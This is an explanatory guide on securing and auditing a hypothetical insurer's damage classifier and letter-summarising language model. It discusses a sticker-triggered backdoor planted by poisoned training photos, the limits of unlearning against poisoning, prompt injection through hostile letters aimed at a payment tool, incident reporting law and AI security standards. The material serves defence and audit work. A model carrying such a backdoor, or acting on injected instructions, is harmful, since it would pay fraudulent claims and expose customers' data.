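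*Using Influence Functions to Unlearn Poisons* describes a way to trace a bad prediction to the training photos behind it. An influence score estimates how much a training photo contributed to a prediction. The method alters the test photo with the sticker and recalculates the scores. The scores of poisoned training photos drop sharply, while those of clean photos show no consistent change. Retraining without the suspected photos worked against three kinds of image poisoning.

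The team removes every photo from the 14 accounts, including those with no visible sticker. Meanwhile, it can return to August's weights if they pass the current tests. It also has to recheck the claims that the bad models rated. Running August's weights on the photos from those claims and sending an assessor only the claims whose ratings differ takes much less time than reviewing them all.

Even full retraining works only if the team has found enough of the poisoned examples. *Corrective Machine Unlearning* reports that when attackers had manipulated 1% of the training data, removing 80% of the bad examples and retraining did not eliminate the effect. In the insurer's folder, those proportions would mean about 2,000 poisoned photos with 400 left after removal, ten times as many as this attacker used in total. The result therefore does not mean that eight missed photos would restore the sticker's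 effect, which the team can check with the sticker test. No test can rule out a second trigger that nobody has seen, so the team should record a passed test as "no response to the known sticker" instead of "clean".

### When to roll back and when to stop

The NIST profile gives high priority to deciding such questions beforehand (RV.2.2). Booth and colleagues recommend criteria for returning to an earlier model and for ceasing to use a model at all, and advise taking the time and expense of rebuilding into account. The insurer's criteria might be:

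| Finding | Response |
|---|---|
| The new weights have a serious fault, and an earlier version passes all current tests | Roll back the same day |
| No stored version passes, or the team cannot explain the fault within two days | Stop using the classifier; assessors rate every claim |
| A letter causes harm beyond what the risk owner accepted | Remove the payment tool and keep the summaries |

Booth and colleagues also suggest being ready to stop using a model at any time and do its work another way. At ten minutes per photo, rating 4,000 photos a month by hand would take about 670 hours, or four to five full-time assessors. The insurer should plan in advance where it would find them.

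The root cause here is the route that let 14 linked accounts contribute photos before the fraud team had looked at them. The team can trace it only because it kept the old training data. If the insurer removes the photos but leaves that route open, the attacker can try again with a different sticker.

### Repairing a model without full retraining

The insurer can retrain its classifier overnight, but retraining a large language model can take months. Researchers have therefore developed machine unlearning, which adjusts a trained model so that it behaves as if certain examples had never been in its training data. Much of this work aimed to help people who want their personal data deleted.

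*Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks* (Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues, 2024) tested eight unlearning methods on a small image classifier and a version of GPT-2 that classified film reviews. The conditions were generous, since each method received all the poisoned examples and up to 10% of the computing used in the original training. No method removed every kind of poison, and none consistently matched retraining without the poisoned data.

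The simplest method is further training on clean data. Against 750 poisoned examples designed to lower overall accuracy, it raised the image classifier's accuracy from 81.7% to 87.7%, close to the 89.2% that retraining achieved. It typically failed against poison aimed at particular inputs, but accuracy stayed high, so a team that measured only accuracy would think it had repaired the model.

Pawelczyk and colleagues suggest that poison moves the weights further than ordinary examples do, and in directions that training on clean examples hardly affects. Experiments with simple linear models support both ideas. The researchers also found that a standard membership inference test missed traces of the deleted data. For a more sensitive test, they added random noise ξ to some images before training and later calculated:

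I = (g · ξ) / (ε · ‖g‖)

Here g is the gradient of the loss with respect to the original image, and ε is the standard deviation of the noise. If the model has no trace of the noise, the average of I over many images is about zero. A clearly positive average means some trace remains. The insurer could mark a few training photos this way and use them to check a supplier's claim to have deleted data.

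Some results are more encouraging. *Corrective Machine Unlearning* reports that Selective Synaptic Dampening, which weakens the weights most closely tied to the bad examples, removed one well-known kind of backdoor when given only 10% of the manipulated data. Pawelczyk and colleagues included the same method among the eight they tested on other attacks. In *Potion*, Schoepf and Foster (2024) improved the method and cut the average loss of accuracy from 5.68% to 1.41%. But *MUBox* (2025) still found that success varied significantly with the type and setting of the attack. The January 2026 version of the paper by Pawelczyk and colleagues still describes the methods as offering limited benefit over retraining.

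The most useful temporary patch is an input filter, similar to virtual patching for a web form. The insurer can train a small detector to recognise the yellow sticker and send matching photos to an assessor. A crumpled or half-hidden sticker might get past the detector and still trigger the backdoor, so the insurer still needs to retrain the model.

The insurer can repair the language model by fine-tuning the downloaded weights again without the poisoned letters. If the poison was in the developer's original training data, this will not remove it, and the insurer should replace the model.

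### What to log, and why drift can look like an attack

The NIST profile's advice to log all of a model's inputs and outputs also applies after release (RV.1.1). For each photo, the insurer should record the customer, the hash of the model's weights, the rating, the garage's estimate and any grade from an assessor. Without the hash, the team could not tell which claims the poisoned versions had rated. For each letter, the insurer should record the extracted text, the version of the standing instructions, the summary and every tool call, including refused ones. These logs contain personal data, so they need restricted access and a deletion date. They may also contain hostile text, which could manipulate another language model that searches them for attacks.

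An unusual month does not prove an attack. Drift is a change in the data that nobody intended as an attack, such as a hailstorm, a new car model or a phone camera that sharpens every scratch. Suppose 4% of the month's 4,000 photos, or 160, normally receive the highest rating. The standard deviation from chance alone is:

√(4,000 × 0.04 × 0.96) ≈ 12

Forty fraudulent photos would raise the count to 200, which is more than three standard deviations above normal. Ten would be too few to distinguish from ordinary variation, and a hailstorm could add hundreds to the count.

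The team can start by running last month's weights on this month's photos. If only the new weights give more high ratings, the retraining is the likely cause. If both do, the photos have changed, which could be due to hail or to altered images that both versions misjudge. Assessors can tell these two cases apart, because they will agree with the high ratings after a hailstorm. With a new car model, they may disagree with the ratings even though nobody has tampered with the photos, so the team should also check whether the errors benefit a few linked accounts, since ordinary drift usually makes some ratings too high and others too low.

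This is slow. If 40 of the 4,000 photos have false ratings and assessors see a random 5% of the photos, they will find about two false ratings a month.

### How people report flaws in models

Whether an AI flaw gets a CVE identifier depends largely on whether it is in the model or in the software around it. NVIDIA's *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models* argues that adversarial inputs and leaks of training data come from properties that all models share, so an identifier for one model would not help anyone fix the flaw. Its one possible exception is deliberate poisoning, which leaves a backdoor in a specific weights file. NVIDIA publishes models and has an interest in the answer, but the distinction is practical because an identifier is most useful when a customer can look up the affected version and install a better one.

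Prompt injection flaws in applications can meet that test. The weakness catalogue has an entry for them, CWE-1427, and CIRCL's *Common Weakness Enumeration* page links it to 32 vulnerabilities. One was in GitLab, a platform for storing code, where an attacker could use prompt injection to read a private issue, and its record lists the affected versions. According to minutes of the CVE Board (2025), most issues arise in applications of models, and a draft playbook covers when such flaws should get identifiers.

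People mostly report flaws in a model's behaviour to its developer. OpenAI excludes jailbreaks from its CVE policy and directs people to report them through separate channels. In *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), Shayne Longpre and colleagues proposed a broader system with standard flaw reports and rules for researchers, disclosure programmes that offer legal protection to good-faith testers, and a shared way to send reports to every affected developer. Sharing reports matters because an attack on one model often works on others.

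In 2026 the more visible change has been in ordinary software flaws that AI finds. Participants at the CVE Program's July forum described duplicates, false positives and barely sustainable workloads. Cybersecurity Dive reports that the programme gave OpenAI and Anthropic temporary authority to assign CVE identifiers. The pilot's rules forbid them to do so for suppliers that already assign their own. The pilot helps flaws in other companies' software get identifiers faster, but it does not create a common system for reporting model behaviour.

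The insurer should follow notices from its language model's developer as well as the CVE list, because the list may never mention a backdoor in the weights. It should also use its reporting page to invite reports of strange ratings and hostile letters, since Booth and colleagues recommend including model vulnerabilities in the disclosure policy (RV.1.3).

### Reporting duties under the Cyber Resilience Act

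Since September 11, 2026, the European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) has required manufacturers to report actively exploited vulnerabilities and severe security incidents. The act covers products with digital elements, meaning hardware and software that suppliers place on the EU market. According to Jones Day's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026), the reporting duty also applies to products already on the market. Most of the act's other duties start on December 11, 2027.

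| Report | Actively exploited vulnerability | Severe incident |
|---|---|---|
| Early warning | Within 24 hours of becoming aware | Within 24 hours of becoming aware |
| Fuller notification | Within 72 hours of becoming aware | Within 72 hours of becoming aware |
| Final report | Within 14 days of a fix or other remedy becoming available | Within one month of the fuller notification |

Manufacturers file these reports through a single platform, which passes them to a national response team and the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA. Manufacturers must also tell affected users. For products on the market after the main duties start, they must handle vulnerabilities for at least five years, or for the expected period of use if that is shorter.

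The Act has no general exemption for products that contain models, but it does not cover every model. Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026) explains that the Act usually does not cover software that users only access remotely, so the insurer's web form is probably not covered. If the insurer offered a phone app for sending photos, the app could be a covered product. A classifier on the insurer's server would then count as part of the app if one of the app's functions depended on it. The language model that summarises letters for the insurer's own staff is not a product on the market.

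In a covered app, the sticker backdoor would plausibly be reportable, because an incident is severe if it harms, or could harm, the product's ability to protect the integrity of important data or functions. The Act does not specify how this applies to poisoned weights, and the European Commission has said that future guidance may address the overlap with the EU's AI Act. The insurer should prepare its test for suspected triggers before that guidance appears, because the 24-hour deadline leaves little time to tell whether an odd rating is an attack.

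If the logs show that somebody used the injection flaw to read other customers' claims, the insurer normally has 72 hours to notify the data protection authority under the General Data Protection Regulation, even though the Cyber Resilience Act probably does not cover the web form.

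## Auditing the work and choosing standards that fill the gaps

An organisation that claims conformity with ISO/IEC 27001 has to audit itself at planned intervals. If it wants a certificate, a certification body audits it as well. Both kinds of auditor look for evidence that people follow the organisation's rules.

### How an auditor checks a control

The insurer requires two people who did not start the training run to approve each new weights file. The auditor reads this rule and checks that it has an owner and that staff can find the current version. The auditor then picks some releases and opens the test results behind each change record. If the record gives 91.4% agreement with the assessors, the test job should have saved a file with that number and the hash of the same weights.

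Auditors can use interviews to learn what the records leave out. For example, an auditor might ask an approver to describe the last release they refused. An approver who has never refused one, and cannot say what would make them do so, is probably approving releases without assessing them.

The auditor should list every weights hash that the live service loaded during the year and look for the change record of each. A sample drawn from the change records would miss any release that skipped the procedure, because that release would have no record. If there are fourteen hashes and only twelve have records, the insurer needs to explain the other two releases.

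With so few releases, the auditor can check them all. But the web form's code may change 1,200 times a year, and an auditor might look at 25 of those changes. A random sample of that size has a 72% chance of including an unreviewed change if one in 20 skipped review, but only a 22% chance if one in 100 did. A clean sample is decent evidence against widespread neglect but not against occasional lapses, so the auditor should ask for a script that compares all 1,200 changes with their approvals.

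Under control 8.34, auditors should agree on their tests with management beforehand and normally have read-only access. To test the data screening, an auditor should watch the team plant marked photos in a copy of the dataset and see whether the screening finds them.

### A complete record for a poisoned model

The September classifier with the sticker backdoor could have had a perfect change record, with two approvers, matching hashes and test results above the minimum. An auditor would have correctly concluded that the insurer followed its procedure.

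Approvals, minutes and training certificates show that a process exists, but judging whether a system is secure requires evidence from attempts to break it. For the claims service, that evidence varies in strength. The scripted test of the payment limits supports a firm conclusion, the measured failure rate for altered photos supports a provisional one, and a backdoor scan that finds nothing supports hardly any conclusion. The auditor should grade the three separately, because a report that simply marks them all as passed is misleading.

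The process evidence is still worth having, because the team needed it to trace the sticker.

### What a buyer can learn from a certificate

If a supplier offers the insurer a new damage classifier and shows an ISO/IEC 27001 certificate, the insurer can reasonably expect the supplier to assess its risks, give each one an owner and correct the faults that auditors find. The insurer should then read the certificate's scope. If the scope is "hosting and customer support", the certification audit did not cover the training pipeline. The Statement of Applicability is also worth requesting because it shows whether the supplier has added a control on poisoned training data, which Annex A lacks.

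The insurer cannot learn from the certificate whether the classifier resists altered photos, what data the supplier trained it on, or whether the weights contain a backdoor. The certification body examines the management system and does not test the model.

The evidence also goes out of date quickly. Certificates normally last three years, with an audit visit each year, but a model that the supplier retrains monthly goes through about 36 versions over those three years. ETSI, a European standards organisation, has published TS 104 008, a framework for continuous auditing. CADE's *The European Telecommunications Standards Institute publishes specification on continuous conformity assessment* (2026) describes the framework as particularly relevant to AI systems that change over time. The insurer could apply it by sending the auditor the results of each monthly release gate.

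A buyer would also want to know whether certified firms' products have fewer vulnerabilities. Vulnerability counts are a poor guide, because a firm that starts testing properly finds more flaws, and firms that seek certification may already have been careful. A fair test would have the same people attack similar products from certified and uncertified firms.

The results from Microsoft's Security Development Lifecycle, and from giving a model security requirements in writing, are reasons to adopt those practices. They are weak evidence for relying on a certificate, because a firm can obtain one while doing either practice badly, and neither result includes a measure of resistance to poisoning or adversarial inputs.

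### Five documents that extend the controls to AI

The newest is ISO/IEC 27090, on security threats to AI systems, which ISO/IEC (2026) published on October 14. ISO/IEC 42001, from 2023, sets requirements for an AI management system, much as 27001 does for information security, and organisations can be certified against it. ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), or EN 304 223, contains 13 principles in five phases from design to disposal. The fourth document is SP 800-218A, the NIST profile for AI models.

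The last is a planned series of overlays, each of which adapts SP 800-53, the catalogue of controls that US federal agencies use, to one kind of system. *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* explains that NIST renamed the project COSIS in October because an executive order had directed agencies to replace "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence". The overlays still cover ordinary AI systems.

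| Document | Status in December 2026 | Binding force | Stages covered | Poisoning and adversarial inputs | Can an auditor test it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 27090 | Published | Voluntary guidance | Whole life cycle | About a page on each threat | Hardly; it gives advice, with nothing to pass or fail |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Published | Voluntary requirements, with certification | Whole life cycle, as a management task | No control devoted to either | Yes for the management system, no for a model's resistance |
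| EN 304 223 | Published | Voluntary requirements | Design to disposal | Data checks, records of public sources, and a duty to withstand attacks | Mostly; the duty to withstand attacks has no threshold |
| SP 800-218A | Final | Voluntary recommendations | Development and response to flaws | Data analysis has high priority, adversarial samples medium | Partly; an auditor can check that a team did a task |
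| COSIS | Outline only | Optional | Training, deployment and maintenance | Links existing controls to specific attacks | Not yet |

Contracts and laws can make voluntary documents binding. For example, the insurer could require its classifier supplier to meet EN 304 223. European standards bodies had until September 30 to adopt it as a national standard, but adoption does not make it law.

ETSI's wording is the most useful for an audit because the document separates requirements ("shall") from recommendations ("should"). Developers must publish cryptographic hashes for model components they share, which an auditor can check quickly. They must confine non-public training data to training and development environments. System operators must log system and user actions, and anyone who intends to use a released model must rerun evaluations on it.

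The provision on adversarial inputs is much harder to audit. ETSI requires developers and operators to ensure that systems are designed to withstand adversarial attacks, but it sets no limit on how much an attacker may change the input and no acceptable failure rate. The insurer's first draft requirement for its classifier had the same fault. A strict auditor would have to fail every image classifier, and a lenient one could pass anyone who had run a single attack. ETSI has a separate guide to conformance assessment, TS 104 216, but the insurer should still write its own threshold and give it to the auditor.

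ETSI requires developers to document where public training data came from, because they are likely to discover data poisoning only after training, if at all. The record should include at least the source, such as a web address, and the date and time of collection. The insurer's photos come from customers, so the requirement to check and sanitise data matters more here. Developers must repeat those steps when they revise a model in response to user feedback or continuous learning, which arguably includes the insurer's monthly retraining.

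ETSI's introduction mentions prompt injection by name, but none of the provisions do. The closest provision limits a system's permissions on other systems to what its function needs and requires a risk assessment of those permissions. That provision is the right place to start for the claims service.

ISO/IEC 27090 is better for learning about threats than for auditing. IsecT's *ISO/IEC 27090* (2026) counts at least a dozen threats in the standard, including poisoning, evasion, model theft and prompt injection. The standard describes each threat, its possible consequences and ways to detect and reduce it. An annex maps attacks to life-cycle stages and assets, which would help the insurer check its threat model. IsecT criticises the standard for largely ignoring accidents and insiders. The insurer needs to add both, since its threats include a bribed assessor and a bug in the training script.

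### Two NIST documents behind schedule

NIST first hoped to publish a draft overlay early in the 2026 fiscal year, which began in October 2025. In a January outline, NIST (2026) moved the first drafts to the third quarter, which ended in June 2026, and planned to finish the series in 2027. At the start of December, NIST still listed only the outline and an earlier concept paper, with no public draft. A later volume for AI developers would map the SP 800-53 controls to SP 800-218A, if resources allow.

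The general framework behind SP 800-218A is also under revision. NIST released *Secure Software Development Framework (SSDF) Version 1.2* (Booth, Ogata and colleagues, 2025) as a draft in December 2025 and took comments until January 30, 2026. The draft adds one practice on continuous improvement and one on reliable updates. NIST planned a final version by March 31, but in mid-April it still listed version 1.1 as final. The insurer should cite 1.1 in a supplier contract unless it can confirm that 1.2 is final. It should also name the practices it wants, because NIST did not intend the framework as a checklist, and a supplier can "follow the SSDF" in many ways.

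### Article 15 of the EU AI Act

Some AI systems will have to meet legal requirements on poisoning and adversarial inputs. Under Article 15(5) of the EU's AI Act, high-risk systems must be resilient against outsiders who exploit weaknesses to change how the systems work. Where appropriate, this includes measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control the following:

- data poisoning
- model poisoning, which means tampering with pre-trained components used in training
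- adversarial examples
- attacks on confidentiality
- flaws in the model

The words "where appropriate" leave providers a good deal of room, and the article sets no figure for robust accuracy.

The EU amended the Act in 2026 and delayed these duties. According to *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* (Mills, 2026), they now apply to the eight categories of high-risk use in Annex III from December 2, 2027, 16 months later than planned. For AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices, they apply from August 2028. *AI Act* (European Parliament Research, 2025) also gives 2028 as the year of full effect.

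Article 15 probably does not apply to the insurer, because the insurance entry in Annex III covers risk assessment and pricing for life and health insurance, and the claims service rates damage to cars. A health insurer that used a similar model to set premiums would have to comply.

Such a firm will want a harmonised standard, meaning a European standard whose reference the EU has published in its Official Journal. Providers who follow one are presumed to meet the legal requirements it covers. The candidate for Article 15(5) is *prEN 18282*, a draft from the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC. It goes further on testing than the other documents do, with separate clauses on resistance to poisoning, adversarial testing, assumptions about the attacker's knowledge, and acceptance criteria. It covers generative models much more briefly, in a single subclause on the threats to them.

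In the draft, CEN and CENELEC accept that no one can eliminate all the risks, and they let providers replace techniques that are not reasonably attainable with others if they justify the choice in writing. The draft does not cover conventional security, so a provider could meet every clause and still have an SQL injection flaw in its web form. Providers therefore also need ISO/IEC 27002 or something similar.

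DIN (2026), Germany's national standards body, took comments on the draft until July 15. The standard is listed for publication on January 12, 2027. CEN and CENELEC (2025) have decided that AI standards can skip the final vote if the first consultation goes well. The EU would then still have to cite the standard. The only AI Act standard it has cited so far is EN 18286, on quality management, and *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* (Ingenieros.es, 2026) dates that citation to October.

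Even with a harmonised standard, providers in most Annex III categories will assess their own systems. Jacobs, Kuch and colleagues, in *Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act*, question whether several of the Act's assessment procedures suit AI at all. A buyer should therefore ask who assessed the system and request the test results.

### Are the existing controls enough?

One can argue that AI needs no new controls, only a broad reading of the old ones. The best evidence is NIST's outline, which gives 11 example controls for systems like the insurer's classifier. NIST adapts the explanatory discussion of all 11 and suggests how often to carry out one of them, but leaves the wording of the requirements unchanged. For example, it extends least privilege to training pipelines, which should have their own identities and access only to particular datasets. The insurer does much the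 same by splitting retraining into four jobs.

The LiteLLM attack and the break-ins from badly isolated test environments also support it, because a firm that applied the old controls well would have avoided much of this. Every extra catalogue of controls takes staff time that could go into applying the old ones.

The argument against relying on a broad reading is that it works only if the reader already knows the attack. Few of the organisations that Siva Kumar and colleagues interviewed had that knowledge. More surely have it now, but the insurer's team still left the training photos out of its diagram. It is also hard for an auditor to record a failure against an unwritten requirement. "Protect the integrity of information" does not clearly oblige anyone to link each training photo to a customer.

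Applying old controls can also lead to the wrong defence. NIST's guidance on malicious code recommends checking incoming data for system commands, much as tools look for SQL injection. That may catch a command hidden in an uploaded file, but not an altered photo or a hostile letter in ordinary English. NIST may share some of these doubts, because it invited suggestions for controls missing from SP 800-53.

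The case for specific controls is stronger, but only a few are necessary. The insurer should keep ISO/IEC 27002 for access, changes, coding and suppliers. It should add its own controls where a conventional reading of the standard gives no answer or a bad one: the source and screening of training data, attack tests with a stated limit, and permissions for any model that reads outsiders' text. ETSI's requirements are a good starting point for the wording. Once these controls are in the Statement of Applicability, a 27001 auditor can check them like any others. The insurer does not need to wait for COSIS or prEN 18282.

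### Questions for the insurer's audit

| Question | Acceptable evidence | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Does the threat model match the real system? | A diagram that agrees with the database's log of copies and connections | The diagram is older than the newest data source |
| Did someone approve every weights file that went live? | Hashes from the live service's log, each with a change record | The team offers only a list of approved changes |
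| Where did this training photo come from? | Staff trace photos the auditor picks to a claim, a customer and a date | Only one data scientist knows how to find out |
| Does the screening find poisoned photos? | Detection rate for marked photos, including the misses | A count of photos screened, with no detection rate |
| How well does the classifier resist attack? | The limit, the attacker's knowledge and the results for the current weights | The team reuses the same altered photos every month |
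| What can a hostile letter achieve? | Refused payment requests from the latest test, and the risk owner's signed acceptance | A promise that the model ignores instructions in letters |
| Can the insurer manage without the classifier? | Notes from a rehearsal with assessors rating the photos | A plan that nobody has tried |
| Who allows exceptions? | A list with reasons, approvers and expiry dates | The same exception returns every month |

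An auditor with only an hour should start by asking the team to trace a training photo. This requires a versioned dataset, a link to the claims database and a log of the monthly copy, so a failure quickly exposes gaps in several controls. The auditor should choose the photo, because the team will pick one it can trace.
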